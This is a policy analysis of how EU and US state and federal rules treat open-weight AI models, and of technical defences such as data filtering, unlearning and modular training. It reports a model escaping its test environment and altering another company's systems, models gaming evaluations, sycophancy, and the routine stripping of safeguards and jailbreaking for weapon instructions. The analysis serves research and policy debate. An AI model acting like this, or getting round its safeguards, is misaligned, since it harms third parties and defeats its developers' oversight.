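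The code makes an allowance for open weights. According to *Beyond the Binary*, it emphasizes safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to users, because a developer can hardly monitor misuse once people have downloaded a model. This is sensible, since nobody can comply with an impossible duty. But it also supports part of Mowshowitz's objection to common rules, because the general duties don't compensate for the missing monitoring by setting a lower cap on the capabilities of open models.

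The Act also does little about people who modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they normally become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

### California, New York and Illinois

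The three American state laws are close copies of one another. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December but thought it too vague. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the March 2026 amendments that brought it into line with California's law. Illinois followed in July with SB 315. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, because a frontier developer will operate in those states as well as everywhere else.

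All of them define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such a model and whose revenue, combined with that of every company under the same control, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an archive of AI legislation, a frontier developer of any size must publish a short report when it deploys a new frontier model. It must also report serious safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistle-blowers. A large frontier developer has further duties:

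- to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks
- to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it deploys a frontier model
- to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or escaping control.

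New York and Illinois require more paperwork than California and set shorter deadlines. California generally allows 15 days to report a serious incident, while the other two states allow 72 hours. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This is perhaps the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a licence, but the statement covers only matters such as ownership and contact details. Illinois requires a similar filing and, from 2028, an annual audit by an independent third party. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the audit as what distinguishes the Illinois law from the laws it was modelled on.

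The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms the amounts in the signed Illinois law. The main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would have reporting duties, but could ignore most of them without risking these fines.

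None of the three contains an exemption for open weights. They define deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly covers posting the weights online. New York's legislators wrote exceptions for academic research at the state's universities and for a public research consortium called Empire AI, but not for open-weight developers.

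The laws also exclude risks from information that people can already get in much the same form, which is a version of the marginal risk test. But the information must be available from a source "other than a foundation model", the laws' term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous advice from its model by pointing out that someone else's freely downloadable model would give the same advice.

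Still, the duties fit closed models better. The laws require a company to report only the incidents it discovers. A company that runs its own service can notice an attack in its logs, but one that has published the weights may learn of the attack from the news. The part of the framework about protecting weights covers only unreleased ones. A theft of weights counts as an incident if it leads to death or injury, but anyone can download published weights without stealing them. If somebody used a published model to kill many people, the developer would have to report it afterwards as harm from a catastrophic risk.

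The strongest constraint on publishing model weights is the developer's own framework. A large developer must describe in it how it weighs risks and safeguards before deployment, and can be penalized for breaking it. If Meta's framework promised never to publish the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon, the promise would have legal force. But Meta could leave that promise out, or withdraw it later as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

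Someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes away its refusals is almost certainly not covered by any of the three laws. The definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computation the person has used or intends to use, and light fine-tuning uses very little.

Meta is well above the revenue threshold, but Llama 3.1 405B is below the compute threshold, so the state laws would not cover a model like it no matter how Meta released it. Mistral's revenue matters only if it trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, and Large 4 appears to be far below that. It is less clear whether Mistral had $500 million in revenue in 2025, and a growing company could be under the revenue threshold one year and over it the next. Investors' revenue would count only if they controlled the company, whereas the whole group's revenue would count for Alibaba's AI laboratory.

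California's legislators knew that SB 53 left gaps. They wrote in its opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may require another law. Each year from January 2027, a state department must also recommend whether to change the law's definitions, with advice from the open-source community and others.

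### Who publishes weights now

In 2023 Meta was the obvious example of a large company that gave away its models. Its main models, the Muse Spark series, are now closed at first, and it has a separate open-weight line called Muse Glimmer. However, MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that Meta offered Muse Spark 1.1 only through its own service from July but planned to release the weights of version 1.2.

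A rule on frontier training would therefore reach Meta's best models today, as the commenter predicted, largely because Meta now behaves more like OpenAI. Meta has not published the figures needed to tell whether Muse Spark passes 10^26 FLOP, but a model that competes at the frontier probably does. Most duties in the state laws apply to individual frontier models, so a Muse Glimmer model below that threshold would not be subject to them, even though Meta is a large developer.

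Mistral is still seen as an open-weight company. Of the well-known ones, it is the easiest for European regulators to reach, because it has offices and staff in France and cooperates on the code.

The Chinese competitors that Webster names are harder cases. Their models include DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and MacCarthy adds that American start-ups and larger businesses use such models widely. Meta and start-ups such as Reflection AI offer American alternatives, but a rule that bound only American and European developers would now miss a large part of what people download.

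### The federal framework leaves open weights out

The United States has no binding federal law of this kind, but it has a voluntary testing programme. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026. It called for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, and invited developers to give the government access to the most powerful models 30 days before release. Officials presented the resulting framework on 4 August to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

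The White House has not published the framework's text. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the details. Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended the briefings or saw the document, so its exact wording is somewhat uncertain.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the framework explicitly says nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. The framework therefore doesn't cover open-weight models, whether they are Chinese or American.

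Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies may submit a model for up to 30 days, preferably when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several parts of the administration will review it.

The clearest counterexample to the commenter's claim is that the government set out to examine the most capable models but defined that category to exclude open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in response to claims that Chinese companies had trained on the outputs of American models. The campaign defended open models against those measures, but MacCarthy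 thinks it went too far, because a model can deserve testing even when banning it would be a mistake.

MacCarthy uses Meta as his example. During a cybersecurity test, its model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. He sees no sense in excusing version 1.2 from the same scrutiny just because Meta plans to publish its weights. He is right, and one could add that a review before publication is more useful for an open model than for a closed one, since the developer of a closed model can still add safeguards or withdraw it after release.

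A review of an open model can measure what the model is able to do with its safeguards off. That result stays useful after publication, even if users remove the safeguards, and officials could use it to judge whether publication is a concern at all. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer to the usual objection that testing removable safeguards is pointless. He notes that people can also strip the safety features from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by distillation. This is only partly convincing, because a company can refuse to fine-tune its closed model for a suspicious customer.

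The exclusion of open-weight models may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to them. Even then it would remain voluntary. MacCarthy thinks it is voluntary in name only, because the government can threaten an uncooperative company with export controls or something else. That threat is weaker against companies in China. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, which China doesn't care about.

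### What European and American law can do about Chinese weights

The AI Act applies to all companies that place a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based, so it can cover Chinese laboratories (Article 2). Offering a model as a free download can count as placing it on the market, and an open licence does not exempt a model that poses systemic risk. Under Article 54, a Chinese laboratory with such a model would also need an authorised representative in the EU, whom regulators could hold to account.

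A company with European customers has reason to comply. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud services abroad and would not want to lose that business. A start-up that only uploads model weights to a website and has no staff or money in Europe could ignore both the duties and the fine. The Commission could then only restrict the model's availability or order its withdrawal under Article 93. That could affect websites that host the weights and European businesses that use them, but it would not delete copies people already have.

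American state laws have the same weakness. New York's applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so it could cover a Chinese model running on a computer in Manhattan, but only if training the model took more than 10^26 FLOP and the company behind it had enough revenue. New York's attorney general would then have to collect a penalty of a few million dollars from a company that may own nothing in the United States.

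The federal government has stronger means, but it had not settled on a policy in August. One person told Axios that limits on the use of Chinese models were a separate dispute about access and government purchasing. MacCarthy would require both foreign and domestic models to pass a safety test to gain access to the American market. Officials could enforce this through companies under American jurisdiction, such as the large cloud providers and Hugging Face, which hosts most open models. He concedes that people and data centres abroad would remain out of reach, so he wants an agreement with China.

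In all these cases, the rules that reach Chinese models cover releasing, hosting or using them. Apart from chip controls, Brussels and Washington can do little about how a company in Hangzhou or Beijing trains its models. That counts against the commenter's suggestion to ignore openness and ask only who is training big models, because that approach works only for companies a government can inspect.

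### What Beijing wants

The Chinese government has the power to stop these releases. Webster infers that officials did not consider the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", and some observers took this as a promise that open releases would continue.

Webster thinks they read too much into the phrase, which goes back to a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed, when it meant sharing technology in general. In the same speech, Xi also asked for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable, and he closed by urging better measures against loss of control. China has long pursued development and security together, even where the two conflict. Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance them for open models.

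Open release has put Chinese technology into products around the world and drawn investors and talented staff to Chinese start-ups. It also undercuts American companies' prices while Washington is trying to limit China's supply of chips. The chip shortage gives Chinese laboratories their own reason to release models openly. They struggle to serve many users and train the next model at once, and they need fewer chips when other people run the model on their own hardware.

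Webster thinks Beijing is unlikely to restrict open models to protect the Communist Party's hold on power, though many outsiders expect it to. Reaching large numbers of Chinese people online requires going through platforms that check identities and monitor what users write, with or without AI. Developers also train some political discipline into the weights, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. An American and British government assessment rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent top Chinese models as well behind, which may help explain why cyberattacks haven't triggered restrictions yet.

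China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to open and closed models alike, but *Beyond the Binary* finds that they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its latest Qwen model may point to a change, but a company can also have commercial reasons for doing so, as Meta's example suggests.

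### Who is bound

In the table, "bound" means the law's main duties apply, and "partly bound" means only some apply or regulators would struggle to enforce them. The three state laws share a column because their thresholds are the same. The table includes OpenAI and Anthropic for comparison.

| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Federal testing framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, closed frontier models | Bound: very probably above 10^25 FLOP | Bound: revenue far above $500 million, and very probably above 10^26 FLOP | Not bound: covered, but voluntary |
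| Meta, closed models such as Muse Spark 1.1 | Bound if offered in the EU: very probably above 10^25 FLOP | Bound if above 10^26 FLOP, which is likely but unpublished | Not bound: covered, but voluntary |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | Bound: about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so no open-source exemption | Not bound: below 10^26 FLOP | Not bound: excludes open weights |
| Mistral, Large 4 | Partly bound: basic duties at least, and all of them above about 34 trillion training tokens | Not bound: would need about 340 trillion training tokens | Not bound: voluntary, and excludes open weights |
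| DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, open-weight models | Partly bound: the Act applies to models on the EU market, but fines are hard to collect | Not bound below 10^26 FLOP; partly bound above it, because enforcement is difficult | Not bound: excludes open weights |
| Alibaba, open-weight Qwen models | Partly bound: duties depend on compute and licence, but its business in Europe gives regulators some leverage | Not bound below 10^26 FLOP; bound above it, as the whole group's revenue counts | Not bound: excludes open weights |

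## What publishing the weights changes

Many duties in the frontier laws assume that a developer can still act after releasing a model. It may well need to, because pre-release tests miss problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that these tests have become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. A company could learn only after launch that its model gives useful help with something such as a biological weapon. Its options then depend on whether it has published the weights.

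### After a dangerous discovery

If the model is closed, the developer can add filters that block the relevant requests and answers. It can search its logs for people who have already made such requests, suspend their accounts and report them. If that isn't enough, it can limit the model to approved customers or withdraw it until a retrained version is ready. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, stresses that the developer can also see who is using the model and for what.

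Companies have used most of these powers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). When Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). Both companies could stop their models from doing more of this, although they could not undo what the models had already done.

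A company that has published a model's weights can make the model harder to find by deleting its own copy and asking websites to do the same, but it can't delete the copies people already have. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI acknowledged in advance, in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), that attackers could modify the models after release and that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access.

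The company also has no logs to search when people run private copies of the model. Many people use open-weight models through a cloud service instead, often one the developer runs, and whoever runs the service can monitor it. But a person with something to hide can choose a private copy. Researchers can't easily tell how far a model has spread or what people do with it, so they can't weigh its harms against its benefits with much confidence.

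If the company trains a corrected version, users of a closed model get it whether they want it or not, while users of an open-weight model get it only if they install it. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week tricking Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, into giving instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot but had not heard back. Even if Moonshot had fixed the model immediately, the fix would have protected only people who replaced their copies, and someone who wants the bomb instructions has good reason to keep the old version. The fix also would not have changed the many versions that other developers had already built from the original.

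### How little effort removing safeguards takes

In May 2026 a Financial Times investigation, republished as The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), found that removing the safeguards from Meta and Google models took minutes. The developer of a program that automates the work told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Mowshowitz's 2023 estimate, that an unrestricted version of an open model would follow the original within about two days, now looks slow. By the developer's count, people had used his program to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had 13 million downloads, though one person can download many models.

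Altered models are easy to find. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of the most common type in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). CBS News later counted more than 8,000. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of the AI security company Alice, said that altering a model once required a senior specialist at a leading laboratory and now requires a laptop costing about $400. His company sells protection against altered models, and a cheap laptop can handle only small models, but the work has clearly become easier.

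More systematic research supports this. *TamperBench* (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026), which appears to describe the same work, reports that the researchers could defeat the safeguards of all 21.

Google told the Financial Times that this is "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Meta declined to comment but, according to the law firm Akerman, pointed to its policy of not releasing models that pose catastrophic risks without measures to reduce them. For an open model, that policy works only if the measures keep working after other people modify the weights, and trained refusals do not. They still keep ordinary users from getting harmful material by accident, but anyone judging the danger of an open release should assume the refusals have been removed.

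### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made that assumption before it released gpt-oss. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) recounts that OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 for further safety testing. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could.

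The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. In that role, they first trained the model further until it almost never refused a request, and found that it kept its general abilities. They then trained two versions to be as good as possible at a single field, one at biology, with access to a web browser, and the other at hacking.

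The main closed model used for comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below "High", its level for capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm. In biology, a High model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The open-weight models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table shows how the biology version of gpt-oss did on OpenAI's four internal tests.

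| Test | Expert score for comparison | Biology version against o3 | Biology version against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge that is rarely written down | 63% (80th percentile) | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
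| Fixing errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Worse | Better than all three |

The models generally beat the experts on tests of knowledge but did worse at correcting laboratory procedures. On the third test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it scored above the experts. A regulator who had tested only the released version would have learned almost nothing about the danger.

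SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the biology version scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The model's hacking improved much less. The researchers trained it on 264 practice challenges and tested it on harder, professional ones. Any gain was within the margin of error, and the model stayed slightly behind o3. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. A patient attacker can make that many attempts when searching published code for weaknesses, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

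OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field and might add a little to the biological capability already available. If anything, the comparison overstated what gpt-oss adds, because the researchers didn't give the rival open models the same extra training. The estimate of absolute danger is less secure, because their training data was limited and they did not try putting back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from outside reviewers, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered highly urgent.

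The test was good for August 2025, and it supports the commenter's view that an open release need not matter much. But people will still have gpt-oss when they have better training methods and tools than OpenAI had that summer. Wallace and colleagues also worry that small risks could add up over many releases, and they think even small open models might eventually reach High.

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. Whether the law should require such evaluations is a question for rules on releasing models.

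### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can try to protect a model more durably by filtering dangerous material out of its training data. A model that never learned the material would have little for an attacker to uncover. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, and removing it later is difficult.

Casper and colleagues, several of whom had worked on one of the main experiments, report that filtering training data can greatly reduce what a model knows about biological threats. In that experiment, filtering used less than 1% of the training computation, though it also removed many harmless documents. The filtered models withstood deliberate retraining that adjusted their weights thousands of times. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole technical field. It does little against toxicity, and nobody knows how well it would work for hacking, where attackers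 and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

A user can also supply the knowledge the model is missing. The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. This matters less if the user is a novice who doesn't know which papers to look for. But a model can search the web for them, and Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of how well a large model finds the right documents in a field it has no knowledge of.

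OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. It filtered the training data of gpt-oss for hazardous biological knowledge and roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and compared the two. They found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. That is evidence against partial removal, but only weak evidence about removing a field completely, because a model can learn a great deal from half of a large dataset.

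### Training models to resist tampering

Other researchers accept that a model will learn dangerous material and try to make that material inaccessible afterwards. In "unlearning", they adjust a trained model's weights until it performs badly on the dangerous subject. In tamper-resistant training, they may simulate attacks to find weights that make the ability hard to restore by retraining.

Neither has held up well. Casper and colleagues find that standard methods fail within dozens of steps of hostile retraining. Developers of new defences often claim that they resist thousands of training examples or more, but the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. The more resistant ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* also included models with added defences, and those defences largely failed.

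Counting the training steps needed to undo a defence can make it sound stronger than it is. Thousands of steps may take an attacker minutes and cost tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues point out, so even the filtered models may not be expensive to retrain. Having to find good training material on the dangerous subject might still stop an attacker, but nobody has established how large an obstacle that is.

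### Modular training

The newest approach is to try to keep dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), researchers at the software company AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere, add small modules to every layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology text, it uses both its main part and its virology module. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the main part only some of the time (half the time in one experiment), so much of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. On ordinary text, the main part sometimes trains with a random module switched on, so that it works with or without one. Deleting the virology module after training removes most of the model's specialised knowledge of virology.

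The researchers measure how well this works with a ratio:

compute ratio = training computation an ordinary model needs to predict text on a subject equally well ÷ computation in that ordinary model's full training run

A model with a ratio of 1 is as good at the subject as an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 0.6 means it is only as good as the ordinary model was after 60% of its training. This is a smaller loss than it sounds, because models improve more slowly towards the end of training.

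In a first experiment with children's stories, the modular model averaged 0.95 on the extra story topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. On one topic it was meant to lose, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the filtered model. Scores on removed topics were this high partly because a small model learns most of what it needs for any story from other stories.

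The researchers then trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering. When they retrained the model on about half a million tokens of the missing subject, it resisted relearning about as well as a filtered model and much better than one that had undergone unlearning.

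Modular training did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels, with an average ratio on removed subjects of 0.60 against 0.85. A filter lets unlabelled virology texts through, and the model learns from them. The researchers think that in the modular model, knowledge from those texts gathers mostly in the virology module, which has already begun to specialise. This could matter in practice, since nobody can label trillions of words perfectly.

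A developer could use the method to offer the complete model as a closed service and publish the weights without the dangerous modules. One training run would produce both versions. The researchers used a fifth of the computation that filtering would have required to produce five versions. With two versions, the saving would be about half, which is still a lot of money for a large model.

The largest model in the study had 5 billion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion. Removal worked better as the models grew, but nobody has shown that this holds for frontier models. The researchers measured how well models predict text, which is only an indirect sign of whether they can help someone make a weapon. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. They expect an attacker with much more data or computing power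 to recover some of the ability, even from a filtered model. Removing virology would also make the published model less useful to people developing vaccines.

### Costly hardware and leaky closed models

Not everyone can run every open-weight model. The smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many ordinary computers have, and the larger one fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and would need about 360 gigabytes even if compressed as tightly as most of gpt-oss, so its weights alone would require five such chips. Retraining it would take considerably more memory.

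Hadley adds in a CTC Sentinel commentary that removing refusals from the largest models is uncertain to work and often makes them perform worse. OpenAI removed them from gpt-oss without making it perform worse, but it had far more skill and money than most attackers. The quick methods used to alter thousands of small models may not work as well on a large one.

However, only one capable group has to remove a model's refusals. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) that, within weeks of the release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a start-up called Abliteration offered a version with the refusals removed. The company markets it for offensive hacking and security testing, and claims that it keeps the original's reasoning and programming ability. Customers don't need to know how to modify a large model and, if a company hosts it, they don't need the hardware to run it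 either.

Safeguards on closed models also fail. People get around refusals with cleverly worded requests, and WXXI News reports that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence and make fake sexual images of children. Some closed developers let customers fine-tune their models, which gives attackers another way to get around refusals. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals in biology, because a determined person might get similar help from the closed model.

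Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do everything that a person who downloads open weights can, and the company couldn't recall the stolen copy either. More often, an attacker tricks the model while using the company's service. Once the company notices, it can change its filters, and the attacker then has to find another trick while the company may be monitoring the service.

### A difference in kind or in degree

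Access to a model comes in degrees. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a range from models that only the developer's staff can use, through paid and restricted services, to models that anyone can download. A developer could also let users run part of a model on their own computers and keep the rest on its servers, although this makes the model slower and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Casper and colleagues see such arrangements as possible steps towards an open release, and a developer could watch for unexpected uses along the way.

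In all of these arrangements, the developer keeps something that users need, which gives it the power to monitor, correct or withdraw the model. Once the complete weights are public, the developer can only ask users to cooperate, and they may ignore it. Mowshowitz was right that, for control, open weights differ in kind from these arrangements, and gradual improvements in tamper resistance haven't changed that.

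The harm from publishing a model's weights is still a matter of degree. Losing control of a model matters little if it can do little damage, and OpenAI had reasonable grounds for thinking gpt-oss was close to that in 2025. The potential harm increases with what the model can do once its safeguards are gone, and with how much worse that is than what people can already get elsewhere. A government can't decide which models to restrict from Zhang's range of access alone. It needs to test a modified version of the model before anyone publishes the weights.

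## Ways to restrict open releases, and where they fail

Testing a model with its safeguards removed can show officials how dangerous publication would be, but lawmakers also have to decide what to do with the result. Proposals range from making publication a crime to requiring little more than the test. Some base restrictions on the developer's nationality or on how much time has passed instead of on the test.

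| Rule | What triggers it | Who would enforce it | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban above a capability level | Someone publishes the weights of a model that exceeds the limit | A licensing agency and prosecutors | Open release of the most dangerous models by domestic developers |
| Ban on using foreign models | A domestic company runs or hosts a model from a listed country | Trade officials and courts | Use by companies that obey the law |
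| Export controls on weights | Weights, or access to a model, go to a foreign person | The export control agency | Transfers that the developer still controls |
| Fixed waiting period | A developer wants to publish too soon after a comparable closed model | A regulator | Sudden public access to new capabilities |
| Tiered release | A risk assessment puts the model in a tier | Safety institutes, developers and hosts | Unrestricted downloads of riskier models |
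| Mandatory testing | A developer is about to release a sufficiently capable model, open or closed | A testing body and a regulator | Release of untested models, and of models that fail if the law sets a limit |

### Banning publication above a capability level

Members of both parties in Congress have repeatedly proposed requiring developers to get a licence before publishing a frontier model, and granting one only if the risk is low. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, says such bills would make it a crime to upload or even download an unlicensed model. Brooks, who opposes the bills, used to run public policy at Stability AI, which became known for an open image generator.

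A legal paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), suggests modelling a licence on how American agencies certify aircraft designs, approve drugs in stages and prevent nuclear accidents. But those agencies can correct a mistake, for example by grounding every plane built to a faulty design. An agency that had licensed the publication of a dangerous model could revoke the licence, but the model would already be public.

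The agency would therefore have to leave a margin for whatever others might add to the model later, and nobody knows how large that margin should be. A generous margin would keep many harmless models private. Brooks also objects to cut-offs based on cost or compute, because open developers who exceed them can face liability for what strangers do with their models, with no clear way to comply.

The ban would probably work against a large American company. Meta is unlikely to risk prosecution to give a model away, and few other American companies could train a model that dangerous. But the ban would not stop a developer in Hangzhou, China, from releasing one.

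### Banning the use of foreign models

Proposals to keep Chinese models out of the United States go back at least to early 2025, when DeepSeek's success alarmed American legislators. Talk of a ban returned in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, report that a White House official accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling American models, and that the Treasury Secretary raised the prospect of sanctions. By September, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the administration was considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign companies the government considers a security risk. It was also considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

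A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, after DeepSeek's rise, would go further. It would ban importing AI models from China and exporting them there, including open models, according to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*.

Amodei's main objection is that the businesses obeying a use ban are not the people likely to misuse a model. The ban also wouldn't address his greater fear, that an authoritarian government will overtake the United States. In the July statement published by Anthropic, he suggests that the most dangerous Chinese model may be one trained in secret and given only to the army and the security ministry. A use ban would have no effect on such a model because nobody else would be using it. He concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says protecting them has never been his goal.

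He is right about misuse, but a better reason for limiting some uses is that a foreign model might contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets an outsider in or changes the model's behaviour on a signal. Just Security cites reports that 10% of American businesses using open-source AI tools had found malicious code in their systems. This is a good argument for keeping unvetted models out of power grids and defence agencies, whoever made them, but not for stopping a bakery from using one to answer email.

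A general ban would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Alibaba's Qwen family is the basis of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. If an American start-up has spent a year fine-tuning Qwen, regulators would have to decide whether the result is still Chinese. A start-up that expected its model to be banned would have good reason not to disclose the model's origin.

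### Export controls on weights

The Biden administration extended export controls from chips to model weights in January 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the new control covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and required a licence for every destination. Published weights were exempt. BIS did not think any existing model was large enough to qualify.

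A second exemption would have weakened the control over time. It excluded any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one, measured by training computation. If a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt. There is little point in guarding weights when better ones are free, but the exemption meant that a single large open release, from anywhere, could undo much of the rule.

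The government said it would not enforce the control, and the chip rule of November 2026 then formally removed it, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Tech Policy Press had earlier pointed out the irony that open models avoided licensing because nobody could contain them after publication. The control applied only to models whose developers already kept the weights private.

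In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the new step of ordering Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that an American company had told officials about a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to their hacking abilities. Khawam writes that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions.

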